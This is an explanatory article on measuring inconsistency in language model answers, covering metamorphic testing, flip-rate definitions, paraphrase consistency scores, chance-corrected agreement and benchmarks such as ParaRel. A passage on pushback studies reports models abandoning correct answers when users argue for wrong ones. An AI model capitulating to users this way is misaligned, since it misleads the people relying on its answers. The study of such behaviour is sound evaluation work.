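# Measuring inconsistency in language model answers with flip rates and contradiction classifiers

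## What an inconsistent answer is and how a test exposes it

A language model is inconsistent when it gives different answers to questions that ask for the same thing, or when it makes statements that cannot all be true. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" but "No" to "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?" The two negations in the second question cancel, so both questions have the same answer. Gu and Chen (2026) use this pair in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* to illustrate a logical contradiction. A reader can tell that one of the model's answers is wrong without knowing anything about animals.

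Language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers usually test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A benchmark normally words each question only one way, while users phrase the same question in many ways. Researchers therefore also measure inconsistency, using flip rates and contradiction classifiers. A flip rate is how often a model's answer changes after an edit that should not matter, such as rewording the question or reordering the answer options. A contradiction classifier is a program that reads two passages of free text and labels them as conflicting or compatible.

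### Consistency and correctness

An answer is correct if it fits the facts, and a model's answers are consistent if they fit one another. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately for models that fill a blank in a sentence, using a collection of reworded sentences called ParaRel. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC is inconsistent, while one that fills in ABC both times is consistent but wrong. The study also tested a trivial rule that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. The rule scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. BERT-large, a real model, scored 61.1% on consistency and 48.1% on accuracy, and it gave the right answer under every wording for only 29.5% of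 the items.

Modern models also repeat some errors consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and collected fifteen more answers to each. If all sixteen answers had the same meaning, they classed the error as self-consistent. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, errors that varied between answers were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Comparing a large model's answers with each other therefore exposes a smaller share of its errors than it would for a smaller model. Comparing them with another model's answers may help, since Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

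Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, seems to strengthen the effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but their wrong answers matched more often. On 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's match rate rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The rate rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and in nine out of nine when Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong repeatedly in both modes. The ten comparisons are not fully independent and several are uncertain on their own, so the evidence is that they all point the same way.

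A model can also be right under one wording and wrong under another. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. One of them, Qwen-3 1.7B, had exactly the same accuracy on the original questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark as it did when each question was scored by its majority result across all wordings. Yet on 23.12% of the questions, the result for the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority result. Some answers changed from correct to incorrect and others from incorrect to correct, and these changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

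Some published scores mix consistency with correctness. Gu and Chen grouped each question with four logical reformulations and counted the group as consistent only if all five answers matched the answer key. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% on this measure with reasoning off and with it on, but for different reasons. With reasoning off, it answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, so in 12.3% of the groups (98.9 minus 86.6) it contradicted itself by getting the original right and at least one reformulation wrong. With reasoning on, accuracy on the originals fell to 92.9%, and the share of such groups fell to 6.3%. In the other 7.1% of groups that failed, the original answer was wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish a model that contradicted itself from one that was consistently wrong on all five questions. Consistent errors are plausible here because the drop in accuracy came largely from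 GPT-5.4 wrongly answering "Cannot be determined", a reply that stays the same even when the question is negated.

### The four steps of a test

Software engineers faced a related problem before language models existed: how to test a program when nobody knows what its output should be. Their solution, metamorphic testing, dates from 1998, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes its use on language models. A number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can enter 7,319 and −7,319 and compare the two outputs without working out either. Applied to a language model, the method has four steps:

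1. Choose an edit to a question, or a second question whose answer depends on the answer to the original.
2. State the relation that the two answers must satisfy.
3. Put both questions to the model and collect the answers.
4. Compare the answers, and record a failure if they break the relation.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write this as an implication:

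$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

A test gives the model f two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and compares its answers, f(x₁) and f(x₂). If the relation R_i holds between the inputs, then the relation R_o must hold between the answers. For instance, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, meant to ask for exactly the same answer, the two answers must be equal. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement about a man followed from another. It first answered that the matter was open, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement did follow. The mismatch exposed a fault before anyone had worked out the right answer. The original answer was right, because the statement said the man was performing, and he could have been playing at home.

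Some tests check for relations other than equality between answers. If a model answers "Yes" to "Is the ground wet?", it must answer "No" to "Is the ground not wet?" Other relations fix a direction. A sporting record can only improve, so forecasts of it for successive years must never get worse. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports GPT-4 forecasts that broke this rule. It also describes a model acting as a judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. Future records are unknown, and bail decisions have no agreed correct answer. The paper proposes consistency checks for such tasks, where people cannot verify the answers directly.

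The method's weak point is its assumption that the edit leaves the required relation intact. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models and recorded failures in 18% of them on average. They examined 937 of the failures by hand and, according to Terragni's later account, only about 62% were genuine. In the others, the edit had changed the meaning of the input, both answers were acceptable, or the program that compared the answers had misjudged them. A recorded failure is therefore only a possible fault until someone has checked the edit. Even a genuine conflict shows only that at least one answer is wrong, and identifying which one requires outside information.

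### Collecting the answers

A prompt is the text a model receives, including the question, any instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), turns the scores into probabilities, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling means selecting each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

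A setting named temperature controls how much the choice varies. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model must choose between "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1, at temperature T = 1 it answers "Yes" 73% of the time, and two independent runs disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). At T = 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 88% and disagreement falls to 21%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. Always selecting that token is called greedy decoding, which software usually offers as temperature 0.

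Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding, which is deterministic, so that a change of answer would come from the wording and not from a random draw. With this method, however, a very small change in probability can change the answer. If a paraphrase moves the probability of "Yes" from 51% to 49%, the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Sampling many answers to each wording would show how small the shift was, but it takes more runs and brings back random variation.

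### Comparing labels and comparing meanings

Answers are easiest to compare when they come from a short fixed list. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model picks one of several options, usually marked A to D. Yes/no questions and numerical problems work similarly once the tester has put the answers into a standard form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal. If an edit to the prompt should leave the answer unchanged but the two answers differ, the result is a flip. The tester must compare the content of the chosen options rather than their letters. If an edit moves the correct option from B to C, a model that first answered B must now answer C to be consistent, and answering B again counts as a flip.

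A difference in labels is not always a conflict. Elazar and colleagues point out that two different cities cannot both be a person's birthplace, whereas a city and the country that contains it can. Albania and Bulgaria are both correct answers to the question of which country borders Greece. For free text, then, the tester has to judge meaning, and researchers often borrow the categories of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one statement, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. For the premise "The museum is open every day of the week", the three labels work as follows:

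| Label | Hypothesis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The museum is open on Mondays. | It follows from the premise. |
| Contradiction | The museum is closed on Mondays. | It cannot be true if the premise is. |
| Neutral | The museum charges for entry. | The premise leaves it open. |

Entailment can hold in only one direction, as opening every day entails opening on Mondays but not the reverse. Two answers mean the same thing when each entails the other, which is the criterion Tan and colleagues applied to their sixteen answers. The neutral label covers many cases in which an answer changes without a contradiction, such as when a model first names a city and then answers "I don't know."

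Similarity of wording is a poor measure of whether two answers are inconsistent. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked questions in opposite framings, such as whether a treatment is safe or whether it is dangerous. Pairs of replies to opposite framings scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower on overall textual similarity than pairs of replies to the same question. The researchers also used a judge, a language model that labels text, to reduce each reply to a conclusion about the trial outcome: higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Agreement between these conclusions fell from 76.2% for the repeated question to 72.0% for the opposite framings. The labels revealed a difference that barely appeared in the similarity scores, and they could be compared with a simple equality check.

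### Other changes that researchers call flips

The 76.2% agreement rate comes from pairs of answers to an identical prompt sent twice, so nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed without any edit. Sampling causes this variation between repeated runs. Before researchers can attribute a difference to an edit, they need a repeat baseline, the rate at which a model agrees or disagrees with itself on the same prompt.

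Studies of how models respond when a user argues back also often use the word "flip". In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions, kept the questions that each model got right, and then presented an argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Adding a note that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average. These rates measure resistance to persuasion, which differs from consistency under paraphrase because a counterargument adds content and a good one may be a sensible reason to change an answer. Every change recorded in *Who Flips?* was for the worse because the models started from correct answers and the arguments always favoured incorrect ones, whereas in ordinary conversation the user may be right.

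In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) object to using a single flip rate under pushback because it counts corrections and capitulations alike. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's pushback and compared how often the model changed its answer. The difference depended heavily on the form of the pushback. On a set of moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user asserted the opposite view with fair confidence, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. A model's flip rate under one kind of pressure is therefore a poor guide to its rate under another, and neither measures how the model responds to an edit that doesn't change the question's meaning.

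Engineers also speak of flips when they give the same prompt to two versions of a model. They often compress a model by storing its internal numbers at lower precision, which saves memory, and then check whether it still behaves as before. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that picks among options, counts an item as flipped when the compressed version's top option differs from the original's. Accuracy can conceal these flips too. If compression turns 15 right answers in a thousand into wrong ones and 15 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although 30 answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why such changes roughly cancel in practice. When a model answers wrongly, its top option tends to have a smaller lead over the next one, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, and the changed answers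 land on the right option slightly more often than chance would predict. Most of this work uses the flip rate to evaluate the compression method. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) instead examines disagreement between the two versions question by question, to help decide whether to trust a particular answer.

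## How flip rates are calculated

A flip rate depends heavily on what the tester counts. In the example below, a model answers four yes/no questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
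| Q4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These twenty answers give a rate of 75%, 31%, 35% or 25%, depending on the definition.

### Four ways of counting

In the formulas below, N is the number of questions and k is the number of variants of each. The model's answer to the original wording of question i is $a_{i0}$, and its answer to variant j of that question is $a_{ij}$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

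The question-level flip rate is the share of questions on which at least one variant changes the answer:

$$F_Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,a_{ij} \neq a_{i0} \text{ for at least one } j\,\right]$$

*PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of reworded questions about medical images, uses this definition. In the example, at least one paraphrase changes the answer to Q2, Q3 and Q4, so the rate is 75%. Q2 and Q3 count equally, even though only one paraphrase changed the answer to Q2 and three changed the answer to Q3.

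The pair-level flip rate does reflect that difference. It is the share of (original, variant) pairs whose two answers differ:

$$F_P = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{ij} \neq a_{i0}\right]$$

The example has 16 such pairs, and the answers differ in five of them, or 31%. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) define both rates in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They note that a question with one flip among four paraphrases contributes 100% to the rate that counts questions with any flip and 25% to the rate that counts pairs.

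Both definitions use the original wording as the reference. If the original has no special status, the tester can compare every wording with every other. With n = k + 1 wordings, each question has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the disagreement rate over all pairs is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<l} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{ij} \neq a_{il}\right]$$

Each question has five wordings, so its answers form ten pairs. Q2 and Q4 each have one "No" that disagrees with the other four answers, which makes four disagreeing pairs per question. The three "Yes" and two "No" answers to Q3 make six more. In total, 14 of the 40 pairs disagree, or 35%.

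Faghih and colleagues use a majority mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the original answer differs from the most common answer across all wordings:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{i0} \neq \text{majority}(a_{i0}, \ldots, a_{ik})\right]$$

Only Q3 meets this condition, so the rate is 25%. A high mismatch rate means the benchmark's own wording often produced an untypical answer.

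Other studies set a threshold for agreement. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each moral dilemma and reports that at least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases. By that standard, the model in the example is consistent on Q1, Q2 and Q4, which is 75% of the questions, even though it flips on 75% of them by another definition.

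The choice of definition seems to matter less for ranking models. On a subset of 500 questions, *PSF-Med* compared its question-level flip rate with the rate of disagreement over all pairs. The two rates had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

The choice of questions can affect a flip rate more than the definition does. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that MedGemma-4B, a medical model, had a flip rate of 0.16% of pairs on a standard evaluation set and 14.6% on a set of 158 yes/no questions. With k paraphrases per question, a question-level rate can be at most k times the pair-level rate, so the definition alone could explain this gap only if each question had about 90 paraphrases.

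Testers must also decide how to treat replies without a clear answer. *PSF-Med* excludes questions that produced refusals or hedges such as "possibly", so a model that starts hedging after a paraphrase doesn't add to the flip rate. Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, use scoring that can count a change from a correct answer to "I don't know" as a mismatch. None of these rates reflects a shift in the model's probabilities that leaves the answer unchanged.

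### The number of variants

Adding variants can only raise the question-level flip rate or leave it unchanged, because each variant is another chance for the answer to change. If every variant has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the expected question-level rate is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Variants per question | Question-level rate | Pair-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 5% |
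| 10 | 40.1% | 5% |

The model is equally sensitive to rewording in all three rows. Published question-level rates are therefore comparable only between studies that used the same number of variants, and that number varies widely. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, generated five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions. ParaRel has between 2 and 20 wordings for each type of fact.

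Real flips are not independent. Some questions may flip under many wordings because the model barely favors one answer, while others never flip because it strongly favors one. In the extreme case, 5% of the questions flip under every variant and the rest never do, so the question-level rate stays at 5% however many variants the tester adds. Real rates should fall between this case and the independent one.

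*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how such growth slows, using scores instead of flips. The study took Llama-2-70B-chat's best and worst scores on each task for every selection of up to eleven wordings. The average gap between best and worst was 29.8 points with four wordings and 45.5 points with eleven. The second wording added 16.3 points to the gap, while the eleventh added 1.3. A tester with ten variants can average over selections of four in the same way to estimate the flip rate that four would have given, and then compare it with the result of a study that used four.

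Majority mismatch should depend less on the number of wordings, since extra wordings mostly make the majority more certain. Faghih and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are consistent with this. When a stricter check on the paraphrases cut their average number per question from 8.44 to 4.37, GPT-3.5's mismatch rate fell only from 12.7% to 11.6%. The stricter check may also have removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of wordings.

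### Flips and accuracy

With an answer key, a tester can also record the direction of each flip. A right-to-wrong rate is the share of pairs with a correct original answer in which the variant's answer is wrong, and a wrong-to-right rate is the reverse:

$$P(\text{variant wrong} \mid \text{original right}) \qquad P(\text{variant right} \mid \text{original wrong})$$

Suppose the correct answer to all four example questions is "Yes". The model got the originals of Q1, Q2 and Q4 right, but answered two of their twelve paraphrases wrong, a right-to-wrong rate of 17%. It got the original of Q3 wrong, but answered three of its four paraphrases correctly, a wrong-to-right rate of 75%. Accuracy was 75% on the originals and 81% on the paraphrases. From those two accuracy scores alone, a reader would conclude that paraphrasing helped slightly and miss that it changed 5 of 16 answers. The wrong-to-right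 rate is also based on a single question. Small denominators are a general problem with this rate for accurate models, because they get few originals wrong.

Faghih and colleagues calculate the same two conditional rates from the majority answer instead of from individual pairs. In the example, none of the questions with a correct original answer has a wrong majority answer, and the one question with an incorrect original answer has a correct majority answer.

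On real benchmarks, accuracy can change little even when many answers flip, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared a model's results on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, under standard scoring and under a method that uses paraphrases of the answer options. Changing the method turned 102 wrong answers right and 149 right answers wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, although the results for 251 questions, about a tenth of the set, had changed.

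Two wordings that each score 80% can disagree on up to 40% of the questions. This happens when the 20% that the model gets wrong under one wording are all questions that it gets right under the other. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give the general limit for K versions of each question and an average accuracy of A:

$$F_Q \le \min\left(1,\; K(1-A)\right)$$

The limit holds because each question has only one correct answer. A question that flips must therefore have at least one wrong answer among its K versions, and wrong answers make up a share 1 − A of the total. The paper derives the limit for reordered options, but the argument also applies to paraphrases. With five versions and 80% accuracy, the limit reaches 100%, so accuracy no longer rules out any flip rate.

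Accuracy on two versions can differ by at most the flip rate, because a question that doesn't flip is either right under every version or wrong under every version. If accuracy differs by two percentage points, at least 2% of the questions flipped, and the true figure could be much higher.

More accurate models tend to flip less. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the flip rate under reordered options. Elazar and colleagues saw a similar link within BERT-large, whose answers agreed in 65.2% of comparisons for facts it got right under at least one wording and in 48.1% for facts it never got right. Individual models can still depart from the trend. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical model that reached 78.7% accuracy on a set of chest X-ray questions but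 flipped on 74% of its predictions.

### The paraphrastic consistency score

When a model gets 20% of a benchmark wrong, it may have been unable to solve those problems, or the particular wording may have thrown it off. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed a score called P_C to help separate the two. It is the probability that a model's answers to two paraphrases of the same problem are both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, two wordings drawn at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over problems, written E, gives

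$$P_C = E[\theta^2] + E[(1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2\,E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

The factor of 2 is there because an answer can flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, each with probability θ(1 − θ).

In the example, "Yes" is again the correct answer throughout and the original counts as one of five wordings, so θ is 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The values of θ(1 − θ) are 0, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.16, which average 0.14, so P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.14, or 72%.

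Agreement over all pairs is 65% for the same answers (100% minus the 35% disagreement). P_C is higher because its formula allows a random draw to pick the same wording twice, and a wording always agrees with itself. With n wordings, this reduces the measured disagreement to (n − 1)/n of its all-pairs value, here from 35% to 28%. The effect gets smaller as n grows, but with few wordings it makes P_C misleadingly high.

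Srikanth and colleagues illustrate the score with imaginary models that all have 80% accuracy. One gets every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest. Its P_C is 100%, and wording explains none of its errors. Another gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem. Its P_C is 68%, the lowest possible at that accuracy, given by 1 − 2A(1 − A), where A is accuracy. The model in the example also has 80% accuracy over its twenty answers, and its P_C of 72% is close to this minimum. A P_C of 68% means 32% disagreement. Two fixed wordings can reach 40%, but the formula for P_C draws both wordings at random from the same pool, so its maximum is lower.

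The score is also tied to a breakdown of the variance in correctness, a measure of how much the results vary between right and wrong:

$$A(1-A) = E[\theta(1-\theta)] + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The left side is the total variance. On the right, E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance from wording, and Var(θ) is the variance from some problems being harder than others. In the example, 0.16 = 0.14 + 0.02, so wording accounts for 88% of the variance.

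To measure P_C on real models, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. One task was to choose the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. RoBERTa, an older language model that they had trained for this task, had an accuracy of 81.5% and a P_C of 86.3%. By the formulas above, wording accounted for about 45% of the variance in its results. A much simpler model, which relied on the words and short phrases in the text, had a P_C of 100% but an accuracy of only 52.4%, barely better than guessing.

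The definition covers tasks with two possible answers. If a model gave two different wrong answers to a question with four options, a flip rate would count the change, but P_C would treat the answers as consistent because it compares only whether they are right or wrong.

### Constant answers and agreement by chance

A model that always gives the same answer has a flip rate of zero, even if its answers are wrong. To make MedGemma-4B more consistent, Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained it only to give matching predictions for paraphrases of the same question. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which reduced its accuracy to chance level. When they added a training term that rewarded correct answers, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be noise.

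A model that always picks option A flips on every question when a tester reorders the options. It also has a high RStd, the standard deviation of its recall across the positions of the correct option.

A milder version of the problem affects any model that strongly favours one answer, because two of its answers will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for comparing two people who label the same items, corrects for this. As *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, the formula is

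$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected if they were independent but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The tester can apply kappa to flips by treating the answers to the original wording and the answers to the variants as labels from two labellers.

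In the example, the answers match in 11 of the 16 (original, variant) pairs, so p_o is 0.69. The original answer is "Yes" in 75% of the pairs and the variant's answer is "Yes" in 81%. By chance, both would be "Yes" in 61% of pairs and both "No" in 5%, which makes p_e about 0.66. Kappa is then only 0.09. If "Yes" and "No" had been equally common, p_e would have been 0.5, and the same 69% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.38.

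Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, a classifier and a judge labelled the same model answers. With two labels, they agreed on 52% of the answers, and kappa was 0.00. With five labels, they agreed on only 37%, but kappa rose to 0.19 because two labellers are less likely to match by chance when there are more labels. For more than two sets of answers, researchers use a related statistic called Fleiss' kappa. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* applies it to its five paraphrases.

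Kappa is only a partial remedy. If a model always answers "Yes", p_o and p_e both equal 1, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. *AfriSyCo* (2026) reports an undefined kappa for this reason in one of its languages, where the reviewers' decisions never varied. If one answer is very common but not universal, kappa is defined but can be unstable. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic. Kappa also gives a lower score to a model that favours "Yes", even if "Yes" is the correct answer to most of the questions. It doesn't measure correctness either, since a model can score a perfect 1 by giving the same answers under every wording, even if some of them are wrong.

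### ParaRel and its revision

ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, is an early example of the whole procedure. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Experts took patterns from earlier collections, searched Wikipedia for more, wrote others themselves and discarded any they could not agree on. As a check, graduate students judged pairs of completed sentences and confirmed 95.5% of the intended paraphrases.

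Elazar and colleagues put a subject into each pattern and had the model fill the blank from a list of possible answers for that relation. They scored consistency on the 31 relations for which each subject has a single correct answer. Their score is the percentage of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patterns for which the model gives the same answer, or 100% minus the rate D above. A relation with 20 patterns produces 190 pairs for every fact and a relation with two produces one, so they calculated a score for each relation and averaged those scores to keep relations with many patterns from dominating the result.

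BERT-large's overall consistency of 61.1% conceals large differences between relations, from 92% for capital cities to 44% for who owns what.

Elazar and colleagues also trained a smaller version, BERT-base, to give matching answers. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly as well. When they left out continued training on the model's original task of predicting missing words, consistency rose to 80.8%, the highest of any version, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. The share of facts that the model got right under every wording fell from 27.3% to 9.1%.

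Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, found errors in the ParaRel data and released a corrected version, ParaRel\*. Some facts appeared twice, such as the maker of the Audi R8, because the underlying database has separate entries for a racing car and a sports car of that name. Other subjects had two conflicting "correct" answers, although the test assumes only one. For example, the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. They removed every subject that occurred more than once within a relation. They also dropped the whole official-language relation, because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. This left 30 relations and 21,830 facts, down from 23,097.

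The corrections barely changed BERT-large's scores, which came to 60% for consistency and 48% for accuracy. The largest LLaMA model tested, with 65 billion parameters, scored 71% for consistency and 75% for accuracy. Atlas-large, a far smaller model that looks up passages before it answers, scored 77% and 81%.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the scoring. ParaRel\* compares answers by exact match, and 12 of its 30 relations have answer lists whose entries overlap in meaning. The list of birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland, for example, so a model can count as inconsistent for giving two compatible answers.

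## Testing with reworded questions

ParaRel uses short sentences with a blank to fill. Later paraphrase tests ask chatbots whole questions in different wordings and allow free-form replies. These tests follow the four steps described earlier, but the tester must also check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning and reduce each reply to an answer that can be compared with the others. A mistake in either task can create flips that don't reflect inconsistency in the model, and most disputes about published results concern one of these tasks.

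### Writing the paraphrases

People can write the paraphrases, as they did for Srikanth and colleagues' reasoning problems, but this is slow. A program can apply fixed rules instead. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tested 23 models on three benchmarks, used one program to replace words with synonyms and another to analyse a sentence's grammar and work out which structural changes it allows. These rules are easy to inspect but produce a narrow range of rewordings.

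Most recent studies use a language model to reword the questions. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and gave it a randomly chosen hint for each plain paraphrase, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice. Other paraphrases had to adopt a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. To remove near-copies, the researchers divided the number of words a paraphrase shared with the original by the number of words in the shorter text, and kept only paraphrases that scored below 0.8. For example, "Who is the author of the novel Dracula?" would be rejected as a paraphrase of "Who wrote the novel Dracula?" because it contains four of the original's five words, a score of 0.8. "Which author wrote Dracula?" shares two of its four words with the original, so it scores 0.5 and would pass.

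### Semantic drift

A paraphrase can unintentionally change the meaning of a question, which is called semantic drift. A model asked to reword "What nationality was Person X?" produced "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" Someone can be American by nationality and Irish by background, so a model that answers both questions correctly gives different answers, and the tester records a flip.

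A rewording that changes a question's meaning can also hide an inconsistency. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* points out that some rewrites in its set of chest X-ray questions turn "Is X present?" into "Can you rule out X?", which should reverse the answer. A model that answers "Yes" to both questions looks stable but has contradicted itself.

Testers use four main checks against drift:

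- **Human review.** Annotators read both questions and decide whether they ask for exactly the same thing. Large studies usually review only a sample.
- **A judge.** A language model reads both questions and replies yes or no. It can check every pair, but it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the paraphrases.
- **Entailment in both directions.** An NLI classifier checks that each question implies the other. A paraphrase that adds a condition, such as asking about a rib fracture instead of any fracture, should fail in one direction.
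- **Rules.** A script can reject a paraphrase that adds or removes a negation, or that loses a number from a mathematics problem.

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases with both a language model and an NLI classifier. GPT-4.1-mini, which had written the paraphrases, also judged them, and the separate NLI classifier had to score each pair at least 0.75 in both directions. Five annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs.

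Even a small error rate matters if each question has many paraphrases. Suppose the checks had wrongly accepted 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases, at random. With an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question, about half the questions would have at least one paraphrase with a changed meaning (1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49). Many of those changes would not affect the answer, but a single one that did would count as a flip in a question-level rate. The majority mismatch rate is less sensitive to such errors, since one bad paraphrase rarely changes the most common answer.

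When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. Llama-3 8B's mismatch rate fell only slightly, from 13.68% to 13.10%. GPT-4.1's fell from 3.09% to 1.98%, and GPT-4.1-mini's roughly halved, from 2.66% to 1.35%. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is. That seems right for the less stable models. For the most stable ones, drift in meaning may account for a third to a half of the original mismatches, although the stricter check also left slightly fewer paraphrases per question.

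In *PSF-Med*, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5, from another company, gave the same verdict on 458 of 500 pairs. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used a negation, and the researchers moved these into a separate set. This suggests that when a language model rewords a medical question using "no" or "not", the result is usually a different question.

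### The HotpotQA comparison

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compared paraphrases written with and without knowledge of the correct answer. The tested system searches Wikipedia for each question and gives the five best passages to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which writes the answer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote one set of paraphrases with instructions that included the correct answer and required every paraphrase to have exactly that answer. It wrote the other set without seeing the answer. The table gives the system's scores on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Exact match requires the reply to be identical to the reference answer, F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and relaxed match accepts any reply that contains the reference answer.

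| Questions | Exact match | F1 | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 37.0 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Paraphrases written with the answer | 36.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Paraphrases written without the answer | 27.4 | 36.1 | 35.4 |

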